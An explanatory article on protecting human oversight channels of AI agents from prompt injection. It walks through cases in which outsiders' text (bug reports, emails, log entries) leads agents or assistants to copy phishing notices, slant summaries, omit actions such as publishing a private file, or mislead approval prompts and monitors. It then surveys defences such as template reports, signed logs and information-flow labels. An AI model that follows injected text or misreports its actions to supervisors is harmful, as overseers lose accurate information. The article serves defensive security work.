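# Keeping adversarial content out of the channels humans use to oversee AI agents

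## How an outsider's text reaches the person supervising an agent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write code, sort email and process bug reports, and the people responsible for them rarely watch every step. Instead, they rely on approval requests, end-of-task summaries, alerts and logs. Much of what an agent reads comes from outsiders, and their text can pass through the agent into any of these channels and mislead the supervisor about what the agent did or why. Proposals for preventing this differ mainly in how much of the text in these channels they still let a language model write.

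### The agent loop and the single stream of text

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A program around the model combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call by naming a function and its arguments, for instance to read a certain file. The program runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One turn can contain hundreds of these calls before the model writes the final message in its own words, such as a note that it has added the file the user wanted. The prompt normally still contains everything the tools returned when the model writes that message, unless the program has condensed the prompt because it grew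 too long.

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes as numbers. Special marker tokens divide the sequence into roles such as user, model and tool output. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could find the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) conclude in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models recognise a speaker more by style than by marker. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which role a model assigns to each token. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning passages registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the markers were in place and 83% when all of them were deleted. Edelman and colleagues studied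 newer models and found that they used a mix of content and formatting cues, which varied between models.

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats untrusted text as an instruction or an authoritative statement. Text is untrusted if someone other than the user or developer could have written it, as with a web page, an email, or a field in a log. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor's input runs as a database command. Programmers can rule out SQL injection with queries that keep input and command separate inside the database engine, whatever the input contains. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation, so he argues that prompt injection may never have an equally complete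 remedy.

In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the applicant has put text in the CV that is meant for the model. This does harm if the recruiter believes the score, even if the model never calls a tool or touches a file.

### Who reads which channel

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper recommends live human monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory human approval of some decisions, and human auditing afterwards, all of which depend on a person reading something.

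Approval prompts go to the user or the system's owner before an action takes effect. In July, the code-hosting service GitHub (2026) introduced a version of this for agents that sort bug reports. An agent's proposed changes can wait in a panel where a person accepts or declines each one. The panel shows the agent's reason for each change and its confidence rating of high, medium or low. High-confidence changes go through automatically, and the panel holds only the others. Whether a person reviews a change therefore depends on a rating that the model produces after reading the bug report.

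The model that did the work writes an end-of-task summary for the person who set the task. This summary is often the only account that person reads.

Alerts go to people who had no part in the task, typically a security team. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and passes them to staff. The monitor is itself a language model that examines the agent's tool use and reasoning, so an outsider's text that appears in either could also influence the monitor.

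Investigators and auditors read logs, sometimes months after the events. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company's agent product records network traffic at a firewall, model requests at a proxy and tool calls at a gateway, so that staff can reconstruct an incident. Ordinary software makes these records, but other logs also contain text the model wrote. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, requires government agents to generate "auditable reasoning logs" for human review. The six agencies warn that agent logs grow long, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it tempting to have a model explain them.

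### One bug report, followed through

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a software project whose agent reads each public bug report, classifies it and can post a comment in reply. The agent can also read the project's files to quote relevant code, and edit them to fix obvious typos. Such agents are now ordinary products. GitHub's *IssueOps* documentation, for example, describes an assistant that analyses each new report and replies with a comment.

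Anyone can trigger a run of the agent on a public project by filing a report. One safeguard in GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, is a filter that removes material by untrusted authors before the agent starts. The filter helps an agent that can do its job without strangers' text, but a triage agent's job is to read that text.

Suppose a stranger files a report about a failed build and includes text meant for the agent. The agent fetches the report with a tool call, and the entire report is added to its prompt.

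If the agent then proposes a change to a configuration file, the maintainer sees an approval prompt. The file's name and new contents come straight from the tool call, though the agent may have taken the contents from the report. The model writes the stated reason, which can repeat the reporter's claim about the cause of the failure as if the agent had checked it. In the evening the maintainer reads a summary of the thirty reports the agent sorted, two urgent and the rest routine. The summary covers the stranger's report in half a sentence, without separating what the reporter asserted from what the agent found. If a monitor reviews the session, the severity it assigns determines how soon anyone on the security team looks at it.

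Unlike the other channels, a log should contain the outsider's text exactly as the tool returned it. The supervisor is safe so long as the display shows plainly that an outsider wrote it. The risk arises when another tool interprets the log for the supervisor. Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, describes how Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that summarises complex logs for people who run cloud systems, could repeat an outsider's text to an operator who had asked about the log. The operator saw the explanation first, with the full entry one click away, and the explanation could include a link to a fraudulent page. Google stopped displaying working links in log summaries, but this doesn't prevent a summary from repeating a false statement.

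An accurate log can mislead on its own. In one scenario from the six agencies, an attacker gets a trusted agent to make harmful changes under the agent's own identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and detection comes late.

### Copying, colouring and omission

An outsider's words, or a link, can be copied unchanged into the summary or approval prompt that the supervisor reads. Copying is the easiest of the three effects to deal with, since a program can compare the summary with the bug report, find the shared passage and put quotation marks around it or remove it.

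Colouring is harder to catch. The model writes its own sentence, but the stranger's text changes what the sentence claims, so that a serious fault becomes a minor one or a risky change becomes routine maintenance. Comparing the wording of the two texts can find nothing, because they may not share a single phrase. Companies have attempted this. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, across 14 industries, that were meant to make AI assistants favour their products or treat them as trusted sources. We can infer little from this count about how many recommendations changed, but each prompt was intended to produce a slanted answer that the user would take for the assistant's own judgement.

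The model can also omit something the supervisor needed to know. Microsoft's invented bug report, for example, contains a request to publish a private file and an instruction not to mention that request in the reply. Every sentence in the resulting summary may be true, so a maintainer could study it closely and find no fault. Only a record from another source, such as the list of tool calls, will show what is missing. Much of the disagreement over how to protect oversight channels arises because a method that completely stops copying may have no effect on omission.

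### Altered summaries in Gemini and Copilot

The best-known case concerns Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can summarise messages in Gmail. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published in July 2025, describes a finding that a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI products. The sender of an email had written a security warning that Gemini included when the recipient asked for a summary, and the warning appeared to come from Google. IT Brew's *In summary* adds that it gave a number for a fake technical support line.

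Google told IT Brew that it was continually training its models against such attacks and had not yet seen anyone use this kind of tactic in a real attack. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google had updated its models to recognise such text and was blocking phishing links. Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive could still reproduce the effect five days after publication, although the summary in his trial opened with a statement that the email contained a hidden warning. Google's help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* now tells users to expect a warning, no answer, or an answer that excludes the suspicious part when Gemini detects suspicious content.

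A similar flaw turned up in Microsoft Copilot six months later. In tests by the security company Permiso, Copilot produced a normal, businesslike summary of an email, followed by a false notice about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a link for securing the account. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* gives 23 January 2026 as the date of the first report to Microsoft. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days, finished rolling out a fix on 11 March and publicly listed the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 the next day. Copilot sometimes refused to summarise the suspicious email when the user clicked Outlook's summary button, and was most likely to include the false notice when used in Teams.

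Permiso argues that people trust a summary panel more than the email beneath it because years of phishing have taught them to doubt emails but not the panel. That is plausible, but Permiso tested the software, not how readers respond to it. Both cases are also researchers' demonstrations in which a person asked for a summary of a single message, a simpler setting than an agent working on a long task. As with the bug report, though, a model reads a stranger's text and then writes in its own voice to someone who trusts it.

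### A misinformed supervisor and a hijacked action

Most defences against prompt injection aim to stop the agent from doing harm, rather than to control what reaches its supervisor. David C advises developers to focus on fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do. GitHub's agent product works this way. The agent can only propose changes, and after it has finished, ordinary code discards the kinds of change the project has not allowed, caps the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. None of these checks, as GitHub describes them, tests whether a comment is true.

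Microsoft's defence labels a bug report as untrusted when it arrives and blocks tool calls that could do damage while that text is in the model's context. The model can still summarise and classify. Microsoft even suggests that developers don't need the system where the worst outcome is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action".

For a supervisor, wrong answers and wrong actions are hard to separate, because a wrong answer can lead a person to approve a wrong action. When Microsoft's system refuses a tool call, it can ask a human whether to override the refusal. The six agencies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, also want human approval "where the cost of error is high", as in the deletion of critical records. So when the stakes are highest, the decision passes from fixed safeguards to a person, and the outcome depends on what that person has read. Microsoft's prompt shows the name of the tool and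 the label that caused the refusal. Microsoft calls such approvals coarse and would like to explain more fully why the user has to decide. If a model writes that explanation after reading the bug report, the outsider's text can influence what the supervisor reads.

Engineers address this in four main ways. They can have fixed code, rather than a model, write the reports by filling in a template with recorded facts, such as which tool the agent called and which file it changed. They can track where each part of a report came from, so that the system can mark or withhold whatever an outsider's text may have influenced. They can let a model write the reports but use training, instructions and filters to make it harder to mislead. Or they can have a separate model judge the agent from its actions alone, without reading the bug report.

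## The case for reports written by fixed code

An outsider's text can slant a report only by influencing whatever chooses the report's words. When ordinary code fills in a template, a programmer has already chosen those words, and the code copies recorded values into the blanks regardless of how persuasive they are. An attacker with complete control of the agent's model can still choose what the agent does, but can't use the model to change how the template describes it.

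The case for fixed code holds even if models never become harder to fool. If David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, every report a model writes after reading a stranger's text carries some risk, and that risk changes with each new model and each new attack. A fixed template stays the same when a company replaces its model, and engineers can test it like other software, for instance by checking that two different actions never produce identical reports.

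When fixed code writes the report, adversarial text can't slant the report's own sentences. It also can't keep an action out of the report, provided that code records every tool call and lists every record. Adversarial text can still be copied into the report, which has to show file names and addresses, but the copied words appear in marked places. The larger gap is that adversarial text can influence the values the model picks, and a template can only show what the agent did. In the bug-report example, code can accurately report that the agent labelled the stranger's report "routine", even though the stranger's text may be the reason for the label.

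### From tool call to report

A report's facts have to come from where the tool runs. In Codex, that is the program around the model, which has the exact name and arguments of every call. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) record calls and their effects where the tool runs and never rely on the agent's own account. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (*The Verifiable Action Card*, 2026) do the same for an agent that operates a web browser. The web page controls a button's label, so their program instead reads the form behind the button and extracts the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload.

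Someone could still alter the record later. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing each call and chaining the records together. They use a digest, a short fingerprint that changes when any part of the data changes, and compute each new digest from the previous one:

H(n+1) = SHA-256( H(n) ‖ signature on the call ‖ result of the call )

SHA-256 is a standard digest function, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. If someone edits an old entry, the later digests no longer match, so an auditor can tell. The paper reports 100% detection over six categories of attack, but it gives only one representative attack per category and leaves the full evaluation to appendices that were still to come. For a supervisor, the chain is only evidence that nobody changed the history, whatever the history contains.

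Next, code sorts the call into typed fields. For *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway, a program on a separate machine through which every consequential call must pass. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments with declared types, such as amount, recipient or path. The gateway rejects any argument that isn't on the list, accepts at most one amount per call, and rewrites values in a standard form, such as complete file paths and lower-case email addresses. The agent's explanation stays outside the fields. A stranger can put a sentence into a text field but not into a number or a date, so replacing a text field with a number removes one place for the stranger's words.

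The template then supplies the wording. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for cryptocurrency wallets, gives the example "Send {value} to {to}", which the wallet might display as "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth". The wallet finds the field for each blank, formats the value according to its type and inserts it. If it can't fill every blank, it drops the sentence and lists the fields separately. For an operation without a template, the standard recommends a notice such as "Unknown function" above the raw arguments, and it forbids using another operation's template.

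Before displaying a value, code must handle invisible characters that alter the display, such as line breaks, blanks and marks that reverse the reading direction. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway shows only characters from an approved list. It replaces the rest with visible codes and adds a warning, and it replaces a long run of blanks with a marker that gives their number. It also converts addresses in other alphabets into a plain Latin encoding, so a foreign letter that resembles a Latin one becomes an obviously different string.

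Free text should be marked as a quotation and attributed to its author. The gateway's approval prompt puts argument names chosen by the agent in their own section, behind a fixed prefix, so they can't be mistaken for the prompt's own headings. It puts the agent's explanation in a closed box with a label warning that it may be false.

Cutting every value at a fixed length can hide the important part, so when the gateway shortens a long value, it adds a warning and a button to expand it. It puts every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title, and flags any command that passes program code directly to an interpreter. Leaving fields out altogether lets more attacks through. With a simulated approver that overlooked differences at assumed rates, a prompt showing only payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full prompt, because it didn't show an email's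 subject, body or additional recipients.

### One approval prompt, written both ways

In the bug-report example, the agent proposes a change to a configuration file after reading a stranger's account of a failed build. A model might write this approval prompt:

> The build fails because the package source in the settings is out of date. I have prepared a one-line update that fixes it. This is routine maintenance. Do you approve?

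A template for the same tool call might produce this:

```
EDIT FILE   "build/settings.yml"     1 line changed
  before:   package_source = "packages.example.org"
  after:    package_source = "mirror.example.net"
Address new to this project:   "mirror.example.net"
Read earlier in this run:      bug report 412, author outside the project
Agent's explanation (written by a model, not checked):   [show]
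```

Everything in the model's version could be the reporter's claim, including the cause of the failure, the remedy and the word "routine". In the second version, every visible value has a source that code can check. The tool call supplies the file name and the new line, the project supplies the old line and the list of known addresses, and the hosting service supplies the reporter's status. If "mirror.example.net" belongs to the reporter, only the second version gives the maintainer a chance to notice. But it is harder to read, because the maintainer has to know what a package source is and why a new one could matter. It also doesn't explain why the build failed.

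### Tying the approval to the operation

Researchers have shown that approval prompts in released agent products can misdescribe the action being approved. A template corrects the description, but the person is no safer if a different operation then runs. Each approval therefore has to name one exact operation, and the system has to refuse to run any other under that approval.

In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway stores the typed fields of the call and computes a digest of them. It sends the approval prompt to the user's phone rather than through the agent. If the user approves, the phone uses a passkey, a signing key that stays on the phone, to sign a value computed from the digest, an identifier for this approval and a random number. The agent receives only the identifier. When the agent sends it back, the gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments,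 nothing runs.

Other designs achieve the same result more simply. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the complete call when it pauses for approval and resumes from the saved copy. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a gate converts the proposed action to a standard form and runs it only if every required authorisation refers to that same form. Web pages can change between approval and execution, so Irshad and colleagues compare the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved ones. Any real difference cancels the action and brings back the approval prompt.

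Many developers don't get this protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software kits for building agents and could test whether eight approval mechanisms bound each approval to the exact arguments approved. Three did, one did unless someone could write to its database, and four ran arguments that had been altered after approval. In their scripted tests, changing the arguments after approval always worked when the approval covered a whole session, and never worked against the gateway.

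They also used Tamarin, a program that checks a security protocol against every possible sequence of messages, to prove that the gateway executes nothing the user has not approved. The proof assumes that the user decides based on the trusted fields and not the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register the user's first passkey, and that the page displays the prompt accurately. Tamarin found an attack whenever they dropped one of these assumptions. The user has to rely on the page because a phone doesn't display what it is signing with a passkey.

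### How much the wording changes the decision

Kodathala and colleagues compared approval prompts on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants outsiders' instructions among an agent's ordinary tasks. In 609 combinations of a task and a planted instruction, the agent requested the action the outsider wanted but described the one the user wanted. When the agent's description served as the approval prompt, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the gateway's prompt, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without anyone's approval.

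The approver in this test was a program that compared what the prompt displayed with what the task implied, more carefully than any person would. The fall from 54% to 3% therefore measures how much usable information the prompt contains, and people would catch fewer attacks. When the simulated approver instead believed the agent's explanation wherever it was visible, the gateway's prompt was no better than the agent's description, at 54% for both. Removing the explanation reduced the gateway's figure to 5%, which is a reason to leave the explanation box out, or at least to keep it closed.

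Some companies already let models approve actions, so the same researchers gave both kinds of prompt to 15 language models from nine vendors. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the gateway's code-written prompt. In one case, the agent added an email recipient and left that person out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when given the description and refused it when given the gateway's prompt, which listed both recipients in its title. The models did equally well with and without the agent's explanation, unlike the credulous simulated approver.

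The fuller prompt also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they were given the descriptions. Most of these refusals came from the test's use of placeholder text for message bodies, which the models gave as the reason in 88 of the 103 cases. Without those, the rate would be about 2%.

Irshad and colleagues report a larger effect on 24 browser scenarios, where attack success fell to zero from a starting rate of 68% to 100%, depending on the model. They too simulated the person who decides, so neither experiment shows how a tired maintainer would do. Kodathala and colleagues' simulation of repeated requests is discouraging. An attacker who kept asking succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests, because each accurate prompt was another chance for a mistake.

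### Older systems with the same fault

Programmers faced this problem long before language models, usually where one string of text carried both a system's structure and somebody else's content. Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, work much like a template. The programmer writes the command with blanks, and a visitor's input can only fill them. In output encoding, the equivalent for web pages, code converts characters that a browser would treat as page structure into forms that it only displays, so a visitor's comment can't add a false login box to the page.

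MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes how outside input can forge log entries. If a program logs the input unchanged, a line break in it can make one entry look like two, and the second can record an event that never happened. MITRE warns that such entries can hide an attacker's activity or implicate someone else. It recommends accepting only input that fits a strict specification and encoding the output for the software that will read the log. These measures stop input from creating extra entries, which is enough when a person or an ordinary program reads the log, but not when a model explains it, as Gemini Cloud Assist does, because the model still processes the words inside each entry.

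In the 1980s, malicious programs could display fake login screens to steal passwords. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) required a "trusted path" at its higher security levels, meaning a direct connection between the user and the trusted part of the system that only those two can open and other programs can't imitate. An approval prompt in an agent's chat window has no such path, because the agent can write a convincing fake there. Irshad and colleagues display their approval prompts in the browser's frame, outside the area that a web page controls.

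Digital signatures raised a related problem. A signature covers the bits of a file, but the signer sees only what a program displays, and the two can differ. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen gave the name "what you see is what you sign" to the requirement that the two match. Under this requirement, a signature could not be treated as consent to content that the signer's screen had not shown.

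European payment law applied this to money transfers. Article 5 of the EU's 2018 regulation, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires banks to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. A criminal who tricks someone into giving up a code for one payment can't use it for another. The recitals let banks use one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). Those two fields cover nearly everything that matters in a single payment. The prompt showing only payee and amount did badly in Kodathala and colleagues' test because an agent's actions have many more fields that can do harm.

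Cryptocurrency wallets are the closest parallel to the agent case because they must explain arbitrary program calls to ordinary people before an irreversible signature. According to ethereum.org's guide *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, most major thefts on Ethereum ended with a user approving a transaction they couldn't meaningfully understand. An earlier standard, EIP-712, replaced raw data with named fields such as the recipient and the token amount. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this a step forward but not enough. Castillo and colleagues explain that field and function names often make sense only to developers, and that a bare integer could be an amount, a date or a percentage. ERC-7730 adds a file for each program, with plain labels, units and sentences. The wallet must check that the file belongs to the program the user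 is about to call.

### When the facts are the attacker's words

Unlike a database engine, a supervisor interprets the values they receive. Outsiders can choose the wording of file names, email addresses and report titles, and a template has to show the reader at least some of these. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge in their security section that a name inserted into a sentence can change how the sentence reads, and that a very long name can push the rest off the screen. They require wallets to verify names before inserting them, and recommend showing every field separately as well as in the sentence. Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in sample code for Google's payment protocol for agents. The approval refers to a merchant's identifier, but the sample display shows a name the merchant chose, so two merchants can look the same.

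Identifiers that the system assigns avoid much of this, which is why the example prompt above refers to bug report 412 and not to its title. Where a report must include a name, code can quote it, limit its length and identify who wrote it. A quoted file name can still contain a false claim, and then the defence depends on the reader doubting it. Designers who need a description instead of a name could let a model choose among fixed sentences. An outsider could still influence which sentence the model chooses, but couldn't change the wording.

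Fixed code also moves the supervisor's trust from the model to the people who write the templates and supply the names. An attacker who slips a misleading file into a registry of wallet templates can make a dangerous transaction look harmless, and one who compromises a name service can attach a familiar name to the wrong address. Fixed code is still an improvement for the triage agent, because a stranger who files a bug report controls neither the templates nor the names.

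Someone also has to write the templates. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* describes how hard it is to extend the standard to millions of programs and dozens of wallets. An agent with twenty tools needs just twenty templates, but only if each tool does one recognisable thing.

### Exact and still unreadable

The tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, can do almost anything, so its template can only state that the agent wants to run a command and then print it. This situation is common, because most of the 15 approval systems surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) request approval for single commands or calls. Claude Code, in the configuration the paper describes, prompts the user on every shell command. A maintainer may see five lines of dense code, reproduced exactly, and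 have no idea what they do. People also may not read exact commands at all.

Banks have the same trouble with batch payments. The authentication code for a batch must be specific to the total and to all the payees, but one file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. No payer can check them all, even though a system can tie the approval to every one.

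Code can help a little by flagging the risky parts, as the gateway does with commands that contain further program code. Narrower tools help more. A tool that replaces one line in one file has a readable template, so a maintainer can understand its use without knowing shell syntax. The drawback is that the agent can do less, or engineers must build a separate tool for each task. For commands that narrower tools don't replace, a supervisor may reasonably want a model's explanation, but this brings back the risk that the template removed.

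### What happened, without the reason

A template also leaves out the agent's reasons. That matters less when the agent has read hostile text, because its stated reasons may be the attacker's. But a list of accurate facts can still omit the connection between them that the supervisor needs. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". After reading a vendor's note that contains injected instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so an approval prompt that accurately described this one call would give the user no reason to refuse.

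The proposed solution is for code to report more than the pending call. The approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact transfer, and states that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". A program, not a model, generates that statement from its records of which data went into each file, and links to the events behind it. If records are missing, the prompt must show that.

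The supervisor still doesn't learn why the agent copied the rows, but can see that sending them would break the instruction. The program detected the violation in 107 of the 120 test cases that contained one. It detected 38 of the 40 violations visible in a single call and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, it detected only 48 of those 80.

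## The case for tracking where the words came from

A template can't summarise thirty bug reports, because summarising them requires reading them and putting their content into words. With origin tracking, a model writes the summary and ordinary code records which sources could have influenced what it wrote. The supervisor can then see that a stranger may have influenced a sentence, or a rule can withhold that sentence.

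The program around the model only has to record that a bug report came from outside the project and that the report was in the prompt when the model wrote the summary, without judging whether the report contains an attack. The program already has both facts, and nothing a stranger writes in the report can change them. But the record is crude, because it shows only that a stranger's text could have influenced a sentence, not whether it did.

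### Two labels and a rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches an integrity label to every piece of data an agent handles. The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The ordering T ⊑ U means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse.

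Labels with such an order form a lattice if any two of them have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. With two labels there are only three cases:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

Suppose the triage agent writes a summary from the project's build settings, which are trusted, and a stranger's bug report, which isn't. The summary is labeled untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). Adding ten more trusted files wouldn't change the label, because one untrusted source is enough to make the summary untrusted. The label means that an outsider had a chance to influence the summary, not that the summary is wrong.

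A supervisor would usually like to know which outsider could have written the data. Costa and colleagues also describe a lattice in which each label is the set of people who could have written the data, and the join of two labels is their union. A summary based on the settings and the bug report would then be labeled {maintainers, author of report 412}. Labels can also protect secrets. In that case, each label lists the people allowed to read the data, and the join keeps only those on both lists, so a summary of two emails may go only to people who could read both.

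Labels work less well inside a language model than in ordinary software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends only on those numbers. Any word in a model's prompt can affect any word of its answer, so the safe choice is to give the answer the join of all the labels in the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, calls more precise tracking through models an open problem. It warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up labelled as depending on everything else. For example, if one model reads all thirty reports and then writes the triage agent's evening summary, every sentence is labelled with the names of all thirty reporters.

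*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to narrow the labels. Before the agent's next step, a screener estimates which parts of the conversation matter for it. The program masks the rest, so the output takes labels only from the parts that remain. One version of the screener uses a second model, and the other uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly an output depends on each stretch of the input. On AgentDojo, with early-2025 models, the system stopped every attack that violated its policies and lost about 2% of task completion under attack. The masked text can't influence the answer directly, because the model doesn't see it. But the screener reads the stranger's text before deciding what to mask, so that text may still influence what is hidden from the agent.

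### Copied words and influenced decisions

Taint tracking follows data as code copies, joins or transforms it. Information-flow control adds rules about where labelled data may go, and its strongest forms also cover cases in which untrusted data influences a decision without any of it being copied. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. A few lines of a reporting program show the difference:

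```
status = "routine"
if the bug report mentions data loss:
    status = "urgent"
```

The programmer typed both words, but the stranger's text determines which one the supervisor reads. A careful tracker can mark the status untrusted when the last line runs, because whether that line runs depends on untrusted text. But when the report doesn't mention data loss, the last line never runs, so the tracker doesn't change the label and "routine" reaches the supervisor marked as trusted.

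Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s, but it is easy to reintroduce. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports it in CaMeL, a 2025 defence in which a model writes a program for the user's task and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. The interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes.

Two formal properties, both usually defined for secrets, separate the weaker guarantee from the stronger one. Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states that differ only in their secrets.

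- Explicit secrecy fixes one path through the program, that is, one sequence of tool calls with a combined effect g. It requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to agree on all public data.
- Non-interference lets each run take whatever path its own data lead to, and still requires the public results to agree.

The same definitions apply to integrity if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". The short program above then passes the weaker test, because each of its two paths produces a constant. It fails the stronger one, because a change to the bug report changes a supposedly trusted word.

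FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues argue that non-interference would in effect forbid an agent from calling any tool that may write public data once it has called one that may read secrets. An equivalent rule for the triage agent would prevent any trusted output from depending on a bug report, which would rule out the severity rating that the agent exists to produce.

Garby and colleagues think agents can have the stronger property if programmers state the exceptions openly. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference, including programs that a model writes during the run. The interpreter stops a run when an untrusted condition would cause it to add to a trusted conversation. Untrusted data may still influence whether a run finishes, which the guarantee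 doesn't cover. A programmer who needs an exception has to write the command "endorse" at that point, so an auditor can find every exception by searching the code. They object that in FIDES, an auditor looking at one run can't tell whether the system let a value through as intended or by mistake.

### FIDES on one bug report

Suppose a maintainer asks the agent to check whether report 412 describes a security problem and, if so, to send the on-call engineer a short summary.

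When the agent fetches the report, code around the fetching tool labels the report's number as trusted and its title and body as untrusted. If the program added all these fields to the conversation, the whole conversation would become untrusted. A typical policy refuses consequential tool calls from an untrusted conversation, so the agent could no longer send the message.

FIDES avoids this by hiding the text. It compares the label of each field with the current label of the conversation. If adding the field would raise that label, FIDES stores the field in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name, such as #report_412.body#. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, and the program inserts the content just before the tool runs. If the tool sends a message, the message itself is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient remain trusted,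 and a policy can require trust for only those two.

To get a summary, the main model sends the variable and a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled U because the quarantined model read the report. If the stranger's text takes over the quarantined model, it can't make a tool call, but it can still corrupt the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes a mailbox summary come out empty. They would prevent this by also requiring trusted arguments, but then the summary couldn't be sent at all.

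The agent also has to decide whether to send anything, so the main model needs some information about the report. It sends the quarantined model a yes/no question and requests structured output. The program restricts the quarantined model to tokens that fit the required form, so the answer can only be true or false. The main model then reads only the variable holding that answer.

Under the two-label rule, even this answer would make the conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore adds the data's type to its label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no to a choice from a list to free text. The answer's label becomes (U, yes/no). A policy can accept this label for a tool call and reject (U, free text).

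Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rule for that tool and either allows or refuses the call. The main model receives any refusal and can try another way to do the task.

### Seven bits or nine hundred and fifty

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. A triage report made of three structured fields therefore has a small, known capacity:

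| Part of the report | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Security problem, yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Severity | 4 | 2 bits |
| Category | 16 | 4 bits |
| All three fields together | 128 | 7 bits |
| 200 free characters (26 letters and a space) | 27²⁰⁰ | about 950 bits |

The last row is 200 × log₂ 27, or 200 × 4.75. A stranger who completely controls the quarantined model can choose only among 128 reports, all of which the designer could check in advance. None of them can include a fraudulent link, a telephone number or a plausible false explanation, any of which would fit in 200 free characters.

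The limit applies to each bug report, so a stranger who files thirty controls 210 bits. The limit also doesn't measure harm, because one bit can decide whether anyone looks at a security problem tonight, and the stranger can set that bit as easily as any other.

Accepting these seven bits is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses the category so the agent can use it as the subject of its reply. The email's author can influence which category appears but can't write the subject line.

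A person can endorse data too. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extend FIDES into an agent called Prudentia, which can ask the user to endorse a piece of text before the agent reads it. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential tool call. The user would have to approve all ten calls if the agent read the email without endorsement, but endorsing the email replaces those approvals with one decision.

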